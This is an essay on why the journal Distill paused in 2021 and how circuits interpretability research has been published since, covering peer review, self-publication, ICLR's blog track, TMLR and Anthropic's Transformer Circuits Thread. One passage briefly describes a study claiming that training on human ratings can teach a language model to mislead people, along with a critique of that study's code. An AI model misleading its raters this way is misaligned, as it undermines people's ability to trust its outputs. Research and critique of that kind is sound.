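Distill's 2019 discussion of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* had already shown that the journal could publish serious criticism. The paper argued that adversarial examples work because networks rely on patterns that really help to predict the right answer but that people can't see. Distill lists twelve authors for the discussion. Six were commenters, including Gabriel Goh, who later joined the circuits team, and the other six had written the paper and replied to the comments.

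In 2021 the editors wrote that reviewers for such discussions were willing to spend "orders of magnitude more energy" than usual, because they felt that the paper mattered to the community and that people would see their work as a scientific contribution. The circuits thread offered critics the same recognition, since published comments would have carried their names. But the 2019 paper was already controversial, whereas few people outside the circuits team had spent months studying the neurons of InceptionV1. A thorough critic would have needed to learn the tools and repeat much of the work.

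The thread on self-organising systems was also meant to include both articles and comments. Its five listed authors included Alexander Mordvintsev, whose early work on vision networks the circuits team credited as a basis for its own. The editors allowed both threads to continue during the hiatus, but the circuits thread gained no more articles.

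## The editors' argument for stopping

The 2018 reforms did not make Distill manageable, and on 2 July 2021 the editors paused the journal for one year, with the option to extend. Olah, Cammarata, Greydanus and Tam drafted the hiatus notice, which Distill published in the name of its whole editorial team. The pause did not apply to papers under review or existing threads. The editors also allowed for commentary in limited cases, but none has appeared.

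The editors had struggled with the decision for several years and had talked to many people about burnout, whether a journal was a good structure for Distill, and how to wind it down graciously. They considered handing it over, but decided against it because much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision". They would rather preserve Distill as it was than dilute it with weaker editing. They encouraged other people to use the template, though a new team would have to start without Distill's name, readers or reputation.

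The editors listed four ways they thought Distill had done some good: mentoring for authors, the template, excellent articles by the people involved, and encouragement and community for authors. They did not think any of this came from being a journal. That is doubtful for the mentoring, because authors usually got it by submitting an article. Without a journal to submit to, few would have expected 50 hours of help with their diagrams from a Google or OpenAI researcher they did not know.

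### The argument in outline

The editors did not set out a formal argument, but their reasons amount to six premises:

1. Publishing in a journal like Distill does little to change how seriously institutions take unusual work.
2. Effort and rare skills limit the supply of Distill-style articles more than the lack of a venue does.
3. Mentoring authors and publishing the editors' own articles both conflict with a journal's duty to judge independently.
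4. A one-off website can be a neutral venue for co-authors.
5. Self-publication with informal review is faster than journal review and gives the people involved better incentives.
6. A Distill run by exhausted editors wastes authors' time and may stop others from starting something better.

The editors concluded that Distill should pause and that most papers would be better off self-published. The pause is easy to justify, since the editors were burnt-out volunteers and nobody owes a journal unpaid work. The advice to self-publish affects many more people, and it is good only if authors lose little by doing without a journal.

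### Credit for unusual work

Distill's founders had expected a journal to win academic credit for work that universities overlooked. The editors rejected that theory in the notice. They thought more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while more conservative ones "remain unmoved".

The editors gave no data for this, and did not name an institution of either kind or describe a hiring decision. They had probably heard a good deal from their authors, but many of those authors worked in industry and didn't need a university to count their articles. The editors also left out departments that are undecided. A hiring committee might have one member who loves a candidate's interactive article and four who have never seen anything like it. The first member can make a better case if the article has been peer reviewed.

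Distill's record supports the editors' argument. The journal had well-known backers, over a million readers and good citation figures, which most new journals lack. If it could not win over cautious departments in four years with these advantages, a journal without them would probably fail too.

The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, has since tried an idea close to Distill's founding theory. In 2022 it started a track for blog posts. Its organisers argue that few researchers keep up a blog because blog posts "are not as recognized as standard scientific publications", so they put posts through peer review and let writers present accepted ones at the conference. They invite posts that review past work, reinterpret existing ideas, discuss reproducibility or the effects of AI on society, or describe research ideas that didn't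 work out.

The track has grown. ICLR (2024) reported over 60 submissions and 20 accepted posts for the first year, and 22 accepted posts for 2024. In 2025 the organisers accepted 48 of 96 submissions after double-blind review, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. ICLR (2026) lists 56 posts for 2026.

Researchers could have put all of these on their own websites, so they evidently thought acceptance was worth something. They may have been wrong about how employers would see it, or have mainly wanted the feedback and the poster session. The numbers are still evidence against the idea that venues don't matter for unusual work. They are weaker evidence against the editors' narrower claim about "a journal like Distill", because the blog track gets its standing from a conference that universities already respect.

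A new journal can also attract authors quickly if its papers look familiar. Submitting to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is similar to submitting to a conference, with double-blind review. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counts over 908 papers published that year, the journal's third, up from 550 in 2023, and over 1,735 since its launch. In October 2025 TMLR joined a scheme that links journals to three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, with a certification for qualifying papers.

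TMLR's growth suggests that being new was not Distill's main difficulty. Distill's articles had an unfamiliar format, and an institution that distrusts the format may not care whether an article appeared in a journal. This fits the editors' view, though submissions to TMLR are only indirect evidence of what hiring committees think.

### Effort, skills and money

The editors had a better case when they said that effort and skill were the main limits on supply. The organisers of ICLR's blog track agreed and lowered the requirements. They wanted to avoid "heavily engineered, professionally-made blog posts", and ICLR cites the "100+ hours" in Distill's guidelines as an example of the standard it rejects. Authors can submit in Markdown, a simple text format, and the organisers prefer ideas and clear writing to moving diagrams.

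Excluding 2023, the blog track has published 146 posts, compared with 41 articles in Distill's five years. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the easier format, because the organisers also offered a famous conference's name. Authors will write an explanation if the likely credit is worth the time. The blog track offers somewhat safer credit than the uncertain credit Distill offered, and its posts take less work than the hundred hours or more that a Distill article took. Both changes probably contributed to the track's growth.

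Many of the posts are explanations of the kind Olah and Carter wanted. In 2026, for example, Clara Meister wrote up the mathematics of UnigramLM, a method for dividing text into the pieces a language model reads, because no clean and explicit derivation seemed to exist. ICLR estimates that the 2026 posts take 12 to 84 minutes to read, so some of them must have taken a lot of work to write. But the organisers have largely given up on the interactive diagrams that made Distill distinctive. A few authors still make them, including three who presented an "interactive survey" of AI systems that operate computers.

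In the hiatus notice, the editors recommended VISxAI, a workshop for interactive explanations, to authors. In *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025), the organisers ask for "explainables" and "explorables" that use visualisation to show how AI techniques work. The workshop takes place at IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference, which lists a ninth edition of the workshop for 2026. The organisers look for authors among people who already know how to design a diagram, whereas Distill mostly had to teach design to machine learning researchers. VISxAI already existed when Distill closed, so it is an alternative rather than a successor. It supports the editors' view that people will make these articles without a journal, but it doesn't show that they can do without a venue.

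If effort and rare skills were the problem, Distill could have paid people who had the skills. The editors did not discuss this in the notice. Distill's 2018 update described editors' positions as voluntary, "with no compensation", and the journal's page for authors still does. The editors may have considered paid positions in private, but neither document mentions them. This is a large gap in an argument for closing that explained at length why the work was too much for volunteers.

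Paying people would have solved only part of the problem. Very few people had the necessary taste and skills, and most of them already had good jobs in research. The existing editors would have had to train anyone else, which is a lot of work. Authors would still have had to spend their own hundred hours. But two full-time people could have done most of the redesigning, and the editors gave no reason to think this would have failed.

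Distill seems to have been in trouble mainly because each article took so long, not because it had so many. In 2024, TMLR had 418 action editors, who handle individual papers, and received about 150 submissions a month, or about four per editor per year. Distill had three editors and published eight entries in 2019, fewer than three per editor. It must also have handled submissions that it rejected, but the number of those is not public.

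To reduce the effort of making interactive articles, Oderinwale proposes interactive explanations that authors can embed in other work. Someone using the visualization method t-SNE, for instance, could insert an existing interactive diagram of it instead of programming a new one. Oderinwale thinks Distill's team didn't make their methods easy enough for others to copy, and that this kept the journal's model from spreading. Shared diagrams would help most with standard techniques that many papers use, and would help little with an article like *Curve Detectors*, which needed new diagrams for something nobody had studied before.

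### Independence without a journal

The editors were convincing about the strain of mentoring authors and then judging their work. But that strain is a reason to give the two jobs to different people. It justifies closing the journal only if nobody can be found to do one of them, which is a problem of money and recruitment.

In discussing their own articles, the editors made the more unusual argument that a structure may be at fault if it makes something good for readers look corrupt.

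But the critics' suspicion was reasonable. Readers expect a journal to have each article judged by someone independent, and they are right to question whether that happens when the authors run the journal. Moving the articles to the authors' own websites ends the suspicion only because readers don't expect independent review there, and it adds no check on the work. The editors could reply that this is at least honest, because everyone knows who approved the article. That is a good reply for researchers as well known as Olah, but someone without a reputation has more to lose by giving up independent review.

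The blog track's organisers tightened their rules to deal with the same problem. ICLR forbids posts that advertise earlier publications by the authors or their laboratory. Authors must declare their connections to the papers they discuss, including collaborators from the past three years, and reviewers then judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. The rule protects readers from disguised advertising, but it could also put off people who want to explain their own methods better.

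### A website that belongs to nobody

In 2017, Olah gave up his personal blog, colah, for a journal, partly for the sake of neutrality. Four years later, he and the other editors advised authors to return to self-publishing. They thought a website made for a single article would still be neutral, because it belongs to no particular author or institution.

The editors cited the example of David Ha and his collaborators, who had used the Distill template and GitHub's free hosting to publish an article about world models, which are a neural network's learned simulations of an environment. Their page was as neutral as Distill's. The editors noted that arXiv was also a neutral venue but supported only PDFs.

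Distill had arranged other things for its authors besides neutrality, and a one-off website lacks most of them. Oderinwale points out that Google Scholar tends to favour PDFs from journals, so research published as a web page is harder to find. To get DOIs from Crossref, a publisher has to pay fees, keep its records up to date and host its pages reliably, which is a lot for three people publishing one article. Oderinwale suggests that small publishers could share an organisation that pays for the registration. Otherwise one of the authors has to keep the site running for years after they have all moved to other jobs.

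Authors can get around some of this by also putting a conventional PDF on arXiv for people to cite, but this is the proxy paper that Distill had complained about. The editors suggested a "Distill Arxiv", a shared server for web articles, which would be a better solution but was hypothetical. arXiv has since begun to offer papers as web pages too. Oderinwale sees this as a basis for interactive papers, although arXiv's LaTeX requirements still limit what authors can do.

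People have continued to use Distill's template since the journal went on hiatus in 2021. *The Distill Template*, a version hosted on Hugging Face (a site where people share AI models and data), is for blogs on any technical subject and supports mathematics, citations, footnotes and interactive diagrams. Hay Lab's sample page in the Distill style also appears on a McGill University site, so laboratories seem to be sharing ready-made websites with the layout built in. This supports the editors' claim that the template was one of Distill's main contributions and that it didn't need a journal.

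Readers came to know Distill's layout through articles that had been through months of editing and review. Anyone can now give an unchecked post the same numbered citations and elegant margins, so the layout doesn't show readers whether an article has been reviewed.

### Review among colleagues

The editors doubted that reviewing every paper before publication was the best way to get the benefits of peer review, given the burden it places on everyone involved. They acknowledged that peer review can catch errors and misinformation, filter out papers that aren't worth reading, and give feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask. It can also make rival groups answer each other's criticism, and double-blind review may make decisions fairer.

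The editors' main argument was about incentives. In ordinary review, authors have the most at stake but little control. Editors and reviewers don't share their hurry, and many reviewers are overcommitted. When authors ask colleagues for comments, they have a strong incentive to organise the process quickly, and the colleagues can concentrate on being helpful because they don't have to make a decision. Distill described this informal review as often smoother, faster and more constructive.

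Self-publishing authors also don't have to fit a journal's scope or format. In 2018, Distill's editors were already worried that the journal's high expectations discouraged authors from sharing early results, and they hoped for more short articles on narrow topics. Authors can publish both on their own websites whenever they like.

Informal review depends on having the right colleagues. A researcher at a large AI laboratory can easily show a draft to a dozen experts, but a student at a small university may know nobody who has worked on the problem, and strangers are less likely to answer an email than a journal's request. The editors said they wanted to help junior researchers and promote fairness in more effective ways, but did not describe any. Colleagues may also be too kind, or too close to the work to notice its mistakes. An anonymous reviewer found two errors in Goh's momentum article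 even though Olah and Carter had helped with it.

The editors pointed out that self-publication on arXiv had become dominant in many areas of physics. But physicists have kept their journals, and many post a paper on arXiv and also submit it to a journal. arXiv lets them reach their colleagues immediately, while the journal still certifies the work for employers and for readers who can't judge it themselves. This supports the editors' view that review doesn't have to come before publication or from the organisation that publishes the paper, but it doesn't support doing without journals.

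The editors thought careful review was wasted effort for most papers, because the audience was the same handful of researchers who would have to review them. They wanted to concentrate on papers that were controversial or important. They also conceded that a few types of article probably still needed something like a journal, but did not say which.

A 2026 post on ICLR's blog track shows what concentrated review can achieve. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind an ICLR 2025 paper that claimed training a language model on people's ratings can teach it to mislead them. They found what they considered major bugs. After fixing these for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the paper's claims. If they are right, reviewers at a leading conference missed serious errors, which supports the editors' doubts about routine peer review. But the critics published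 their findings in a reviewed venue, which presumably helped make so much checking worthwhile.

Filtering has become more important since 2021, because AI systems can now write papers. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) found that a coding agent given a few example papers and an outline of the research process could produce a plausible workshop submission after a few hours of computing. NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Raffel considers acceptance a noisy but somewhat meaningful signal of a paper's future impact, and worries that the strain on reviewers could destroy that signal.

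This development makes the editors' advice harder to follow in one respect. If anyone can produce a plausible paper in an afternoon, readers need more help choosing what to read, and self-publication gives them none. But it also makes reviewing every paper harder, and the editors already thought that reviewing everything was a mistake. TMLR has responded by limiting how many papers an author can submit each year. Raffel has suggested, among other things, a conference made up only of invited talks by people whose work from the past year or so has turned out to matter. This is closer to the editors' thinking, because nobody could submit their own papers and the organisers would only spend time on work that someone else had found valuable.

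### Making room for a successor

The editors' last reason for stopping was that Distill might do harm if they kept running it while tired. The first harm was slow reviews, though the editors could have warned authors about the wait, and some might well have accepted it for the sake of a Distill article. The editors had also lost faith in Distill's model. The journal often came up in discussions of publishing as a good example of what a journal could do, and they didn't want others to copy it without knowing its drawbacks.

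The editors also suspected that Distill took up "institutional space", and that someone who could do it better wasn't trying because Distill already existed. This can be partly checked, since Distill has now been on hiatus for five years. The blog track and TMLR both started in 2022, which fits the suspicion, but neither is much like Distill, and there's no sign that Distill had been holding either of them back. In 2025 Oderinwale wrote that Distill still had no successor.

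The Alignment Journal is a newer attempt at a journal in a neighbouring field, and its founders have avoided leaving all the work to two or three people. But it covers a particular subject, whereas Distill was built around a way of explaining things. Someone with an interactive article on optimisation would have no more reason to send it to the Alignment Journal than to any other specialist journal.

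The amount of work the articles took seems to explain the lack of a successor better than Distill's existence does, and the editors gave the same diagnosis. An indefinite hiatus is also an odd way to make room for others. The editors have declined to hand the journal over and might bring it back, so they still have a claim on the idea. If they wanted others to try, they could have closed Distill for good or passed on the name.

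A journal can change hands. TMLR has replaced all three of its founding editors-in-chief, Kyunghyun Cho, Raia Hadsell and Hugo Larochelle, and now lists five others. It also gives its volunteers a rest. At the end of 2024, it closed to new submissions for five weeks and announced when it would reopen. Distill's editors did not try to find replacements because people with the journal's particular taste are harder to replace than editors of conventional papers, but their choice to protect the original vision also meant ending it.

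New ventures also draw on a small group of volunteers. Fabian Pedregosa, for instance, was TMLR's founding managing editor and helped organise the ICLR blog track in 2024. Even if Distill left room for new ventures, there may not have been many people free to run them.

### Anthropic and the timing of the hiatus

The writer of the newsletter Dynamically Typed called Distill his favourite machine learning journal and said he would miss its polished articles, but understood the decision to go on hiatus. A month earlier, he had hoped that the founding of Anthropic, a new AI safety company, wouldn't affect the journal. He described Anthropic as started by many of the people behind Distill, and reported that it had raised $124 million. In Dynamically Typed's *ML Research links*, he wondered whether he had "jinxed" the journal.

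The editors did not mention Anthropic in the notice, so any link between its founding and the hiatus is conjecture, though a natural one, because starting a company leaves little time for unpaid editing. They gave only "Distill" as their affiliation, so the notice doesn't show where each of them worked. Olah was one of Anthropic's founders, but Arvind Satyanarayan was at MIT and Cammarata was still at OpenAI, so the editorial team had not all moved to the new company.

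The editors' doubts also predated Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. For a few years they had been discussing whether to stop, and in 2018 they had described themselves as severely overworked. Olah's new job may have affected when they stopped, particularly since he had done so much of the mentoring, but it can't explain why they had come to think that Distill shouldn't be a journal.

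## What circuits research lost and gained

Several of the researchers behind the circuits thread had moved to Anthropic by the time Distill stopped, and they followed the editors' advice to self-publish. In December 2021 they opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They wrote on its index page, "Previously we would have submitted to Distill", and explained that with the journal on hiatus they were copying David Ha's practice of making a website for each project. They hoped to reverse-engineer language models as the Distill thread had tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1.

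### What the new thread has published

The team began with exercises and rough video talks on 17 December 2021. The first paper, Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), came out five days later. By July 2026 the Transformer Circuits Thread's feed listed 54 items, not counting a link back to the Distill thread. Nineteen are Circuits Updates, which collect small results from the team. The other 35 range from software and short notes to papers with dozens of figures. Distill's circuits thread published nine articles in 13 months, but each took far more work than a typical update.

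Anthropic's circuits team asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting (*Circuits Updates*, 2024 and 2025). Some updates make minor points that the team doesn't expect to turn into a paper. Longer pieces can also be informal. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* an informal note and describe its findings as preliminary. Distill's editors wanted more short articles on narrow topics in 2018, and the circuits team has since produced many of them.

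The main papers follow a fairly continuous line. A March 2022 paper covers induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, some find an earlier A and others look at what came after it, so the model can predict B. For a September 2022 paper on superposition, the team trained very small networks to store more features than they had neurons. It then used sparse autoencoders to separate such features, first in a one-layer transformer (October 2023) and then in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models (May 2024).

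Two long papers on attribution graphs appeared on 27 March 2025. An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features influenced which others while the model answered one particular prompt. The first paper describes the method, and the second, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs explain one example at a time, which is less than contributors to the Distill thread had hoped for. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. Superposition creates these connections, which make it hard to describe a model's circuits in general.

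The most discussed paper of 2026 is by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is about words that a model is ready to say but may never write. Suppose *h* is the list of numbers the model holds at layer ℓ while it processes the word at position *t*. The researchers calculated how a small change in *h* would alter the final layer at that position and at every later position *t*′, and averaged the results over a thousand samples of text:

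J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying *h* by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens and use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that it picks out.

They then changed what they had found to see whether the model used it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude, asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience, a small shared channel that many brain systems can read. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when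 it enters this channel.

### Where other groups publish

Circuits research outside Anthropic has no single publication venue. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023, researchers in the field shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They seldom put it on arXiv or submitted it to conferences. Some people who worried about AI risk argued against publication because they thought the findings would help make AI more powerful.

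Researchers then began to submit to the large machine learning conferences. A paper on sparse autoencoders by Hoagy Cunningham and others appeared at ICLR in 2024, and TMLR published a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety the same year. The field got its own workshop at ICML in 2024, and universities in New England started a series of meetings. Researchers also kept posting on forums. A researcher outside Anthropic can therefore get a circuits paper reviewed more easily than in 2020, though usually as a PDF of limited length with fixed figures.

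### An article from each thread

*Curve Detectors*, from 2020, and the Gurnee paper are both ambitious articles by teams at a single laboratory, and both have interactive figures.

| | *Curve Detectors* | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Distill | The thread's own website, run by Anthropic researchers |
| DOI | Yes | None in the citation, which gives a web address |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution | None next to the citation details |
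| Named reviewers | None, but thanks to nine people for detailed feedback | Thanks to three people for help with reviewing, and to 23 others for feedback |
| Public review log | No formal reviews to record | None |
| Outside comments | None published | Three invited commentaries by seven people |
| Corrections | Readers could report errors on GitHub | No procedure next to the citation details |
| Archiving | Distill kept several copies and deposited its articles with the Internet Archive | No arrangement on the thread's index page |
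| Interactive figures | Clickable photographs, with notebooks for reproducing the results | A viewer for the lens's word lists, with an online demonstration on open models |

Distill kept better records, but Gurnee and colleagues exposed their work to more public criticism. Neither article went through formal peer review.

In the Gurnee paper's interactive figures, a reader can hover over a grid of words and layers to see which word the lens ranks first, or pin a word and follow its rank through the model. Like the clickable photographs in *Curve Detectors*, these figures let readers look for cases that don't fit, though mainly among examples the authors chose.

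A more important difference between the networks is that InceptionV1 was public, so anyone could repeat the work in *Curve Detectors* on the same neurons, while Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts, which is enough to test the method on another model but not to check their results on Claude. If the method failed elsewhere, they could answer that the other model works differently.

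### Dates, identifiers and copies

The team has found a reasonable substitute for registration by a journal. Each thread paper carries a date and a ready-made citation, and other researchers cite these papers often. A date on the team's own website is weaker evidence of priority than one from an outside body, but the team has also put some of its papers on arXiv, which records when each version arrived. These include the 2022 paper on superposition and a 2026 paper on emotion concepts. Papers that appear only on the thread's website lack that outside record.

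The field has lost more in preservation. Distill's Creative Commons licence let libraries copy anything in the journal without asking. A library may have to ask Anthropic before it can keep a thread paper that has no such licence. An arXiv copy saves the text and static figures but not the interactive viewer. The Internet Archive, which copies much of the public web, may have saved some of the pages anyway, but interactive pages often work badly in such copies.

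Distill never finished its arrangements for preserving its articles, but its editors had at least decided that the articles should remain readable after the journal was gone. The company that pays for the thread's website has no similar duty to the scientific record, and its priorities may be quite different in twenty years.

### Can invited comments replace peer review?

The circuits thread was never peer reviewed, even before the hiatus. But the article on multimodal neurons, by many of the same people, went through Distill's ordinary review process in 2021, and anyone can still read its three reviews. Since the hiatus, nobody can get that kind of public review for a long interactive article about the inside of a neural network.

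In its place, the team invites comments on some of its papers. It got the idea for the comments on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) partly from Distill's 2019 discussion article. The superposition paper has ten comments, nine of them with at least one author from outside the original team. In six, the commenters reported that they had independently repeated at least some of the results. These commenters included people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, who worked from an early draft and wrote their own code. In 2024 another reader published a code companion to the paper after setting out to reproduce every plot in it. This brings the number of public replications of some or all of the paper to at least seven.

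A few commenters extended the results as well as confirming them. In the simplest version of the experiment, a network has to store two features in a single number. The original team had expected the network either to drop one feature or to give the two opposite signs. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly and found that when both features are important and often present, the network instead gives them nearly the same weight and confuses them. The team replied that it hadn't realised this could happen unless the features were correlated.

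Neel Nanda, who had worked on some of the thread's earlier papers, described a test of the claim that features are directions. Other researchers had trained a network on games of Othello and found that it kept track of the board, but apparently not in a form that a simple linear method could read. Olah suggested that the researchers might be looking for the wrong features. Nanda then found that the linear method worked once he labelled the pieces "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. Because the claim could have failed this test, the result supports it more strongly than most conference reviewers could.

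Anthropic published three commentaries on the 2026 paper together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They also host their own part themselves, as Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In it, they note that the paper was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they discussed it with one of its authors.

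They had objected, for instance, that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. Later analyses found that when the model reads something ambiguous, its early layers represent the ambiguity, and then the J-space quickly settles on one meaning. They also thought the J-space's capacity of about 25 concepts was suspiciously large compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind. Further analysis suggested that the words amount to only about six coherent ideas. A good peer reviewer might have asked for the same experiments.

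Nanda, who by then led a team at Google DeepMind, replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens helps to read it, but he was less sure about the finer details of the memory's structure and declined to judge the comparison with consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Those are two replications, one of them very limited, though the paper is only three months old.

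This is an impressive amount of checking, but the authors chose who did it. Dehaene and Naccache have an obvious interest in evidence for their own theory, and they called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. The third group of commentators, four AI consciousness researchers, was more reserved and thought the case for a global workspace was inconclusive. None of the seven could have stopped publication or insisted on a change. In a Distill discussion article, authors could not ignore their critics so easily, because an editor ran the exchange.

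Inviting comments also works best for papers that already attract attention. Well-known neuroscientists will spend weeks on a claim about consciousness in Claude, but probably not on a note about a better way to train an autoencoder. To judge the updates, readers mostly have the team's own warning that the results are preliminary. Colleagues check some of this work, though, and one piece in the April 2025 update lists two team members as its editors.

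### The dispute with academic researchers

Many of the complaints about circuits research come from academics who study language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community that had been studying the internals of these models since about 2016. It had run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had an interpretability track. When the circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, they mostly did not engage with this work, and academics later accused them of reinventing old methods.

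Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one run to another to see what changes. In a popular guide, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. A peer reviewer who knew the literature would probably have caught this. Saphra and Wiegreffe's other evidence is less direct, because it concerns a paper on controlling models through their representations that did not come from the circuits team. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that this paper had ignored about five years of relevant research.

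The complaint about rediscovery continues in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), which also gives the reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms provide a deeper understanding than earlier methods did. Both can be true, since a group may find a better explanation of how a model works and still fail to credit the people who invented the tools it used.

Open publication has corrected some of these omissions. After the superposition paper came out, readers pointed the team to earlier work it had missed, and the team added a section about that work and thanked them. This is quicker than a formal journal correction, but many people had already read the original. Such corrections also depend on the right readers seeing the paper, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that many academics did not know this community existed, because it did not publish where they would look.

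Criticism of the 2026 paper is partly about its form. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, a commentator complained that press releases and research were becoming hard to tell apart. He compared large, rapid releases to the Gish gallop, the debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. He also thought the J-space was an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues had said that they took no position on subjective experience, so he may partly be criticizing a claim they did not make. A Distill discussion article would have put his objection and their answer on the same page, but readers now have to find both and work out whether one answers the other.

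Defenders of the thread can fairly reply that ordinary peer review would not have solved the hardest problem. A conference reviewer would have had a few weeks, several other papers to read and no access to Claude's weights. Nanda was interested enough to run the method himself, and he reported that it needs only about ten short samples of text to work reasonably well. A working replication is better evidence for a method than a favourable review, but readers still have to trust Anthropic on claims about the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in particular.

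Distill's name may not have provided much certification either. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who know the field's history well, describe the original circuits thread as a series of "blogposts by OpenAI researchers". They call the later papers blog posts too, so they evidently put both threads in the same category despite the first one's DOI, ISSN and publication in a reputable journal.

### Readers and neutral ground

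The thread has had no trouble finding readers. Cunningham's group and Anthropic's worked on sparse autoencoders for language models at about the same time, and both had results by the autumn of 2023. Cunningham's group took its paper through peer review at a leading conference, while Anthropic published on its own site. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it was Anthropic's results that inspired a flurry of further research. The lack of a journal clearly did not prevent the paper from being influential. The venue can't explain the whole difference, though, because Anthropic had more staff and computing power, and its article was longer and more polished.

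Anthropic also does some of the explanatory work that Distill's founders had wanted. Its short account of the 2026 paper covers the main experiments in plain language and links to the code, the demonstration and the outside commentary. This helps readers, but they may mistake a company's summary for an independent one. For example, Gurnee and colleagues spend several pages of the full paper on what the lens may miss, while the summary includes only a brief note that it is an imperfect tool.

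Someone who came to Distill for a tutorial on t-SNE or momentum might stay for an article on curve detectors, whereas the thread mainly attracts people who already want to read about interpretability. No figures for the thread's readership are public, so it is impossible to tell whether it has gained more specialists than it has lost casual readers.

Circuits research more clearly lost its neutral ground. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27 authors, who all give Anthropic as their affiliation. They include Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who had wanted Distill to be neutral ground. The thread's web address doesn't contain Anthropic's name, but its feed describes it as Anthropic's interpretability research. The team did say on the index page that the site might one day carry collaborations with other institutions, and the superposition paper had one author at Harvard.

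The contrast with the Distill thread is limited, because most of that thread's authors had also worked for one company, OpenAI. The circuits researchers made little use of Distill's neutrality. Its loss most affected researchers who might have used it later, such as a university group wanting to publish with Anthropic on equal terms. They can still use arXiv, a conference or their own website.

Some outsiders have joined the team instead. Adam Jermyn commented on the superposition paper as an independent researcher in 2022. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025, lists him and Cunningham among its 27 authors. A year later, Gurnee and colleagues thanked Jermyn for helping to review their paper. Hiring good critics strengthens a laboratory's internal review but leaves fewer of them to review its work from outside.

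### Help for newcomers, speed and format

Newcomers to circuits research can get more help now than in 2021, but of a different kind. Anthropic's exercises and videos were on the site before its first paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe single out MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, as an important way into the field for people from outside machine learning. There are also reading groups, forums and guides. These all teach people how to do the research, whereas Distill's editors taught authors how to explain it, and nothing has replaced 50 hours of help from a good designer. That loss hardly affects the circuits team, which employs Olah and Carter, but it does affect people like Andreas Madsen, who wrote his Distill article alone.

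Researchers can now publish small results faster. The team put out eight Circuits Updates in 2024, and a journal could not easily have reviewed each one at that pace. Other people can respond just as quickly. A forum post announced an open-source replication of sparse crosscoders, a method for comparing features across layers or models, two days after the date on Anthropic's preliminary note about them.

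For a major paper with outside comments, the gain is smaller. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the workspace paper with its authors at the end of May and in early June 2026, and the paper came out about five weeks later, on 6 July. Distill's review could be as quick, though an author might wait four months or more. The important difference is that Anthropic could choose the publication date.

The circuits team had plenty of freedom over format at Distill and has even more now. It can publish software, talks, half-finished ideas and articles of any length. It has kept making interactive tools, including HeadVis, a 2026 program for exploring attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words).

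This freedom has a drawback for readers. Distill also had no word limit, but it warned authors that it was easy to ramble, and an editor could ask them to cut. The circuits team had split its planned paper on curves into three, but in 2026 Gurnee and colleagues combined a new lens, a theory of how models reason, several safety tests and a new training method in one paper with more than fifty figures. They may have wanted readers to see how the parts fit together, but a critic could have answered a shorter paper much sooner.

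### What the hiatus can and cannot explain

Three other changes came at nearly the same time as the hiatus, so comparing circuits research before and after July 2021 doesn't isolate the effect of losing Distill.

Many of the researchers changed employers. The last article in Distill's circuits thread came out on 8 April 2021, almost three months before the editors announced the hiatus. By then Anthropic was being set up, and a team that had worked together at OpenAI was splitting up. The eight-month gap between that article and the new thread would probably have occurred even without the hiatus, since the researchers had to build new tools for a new kind of network.

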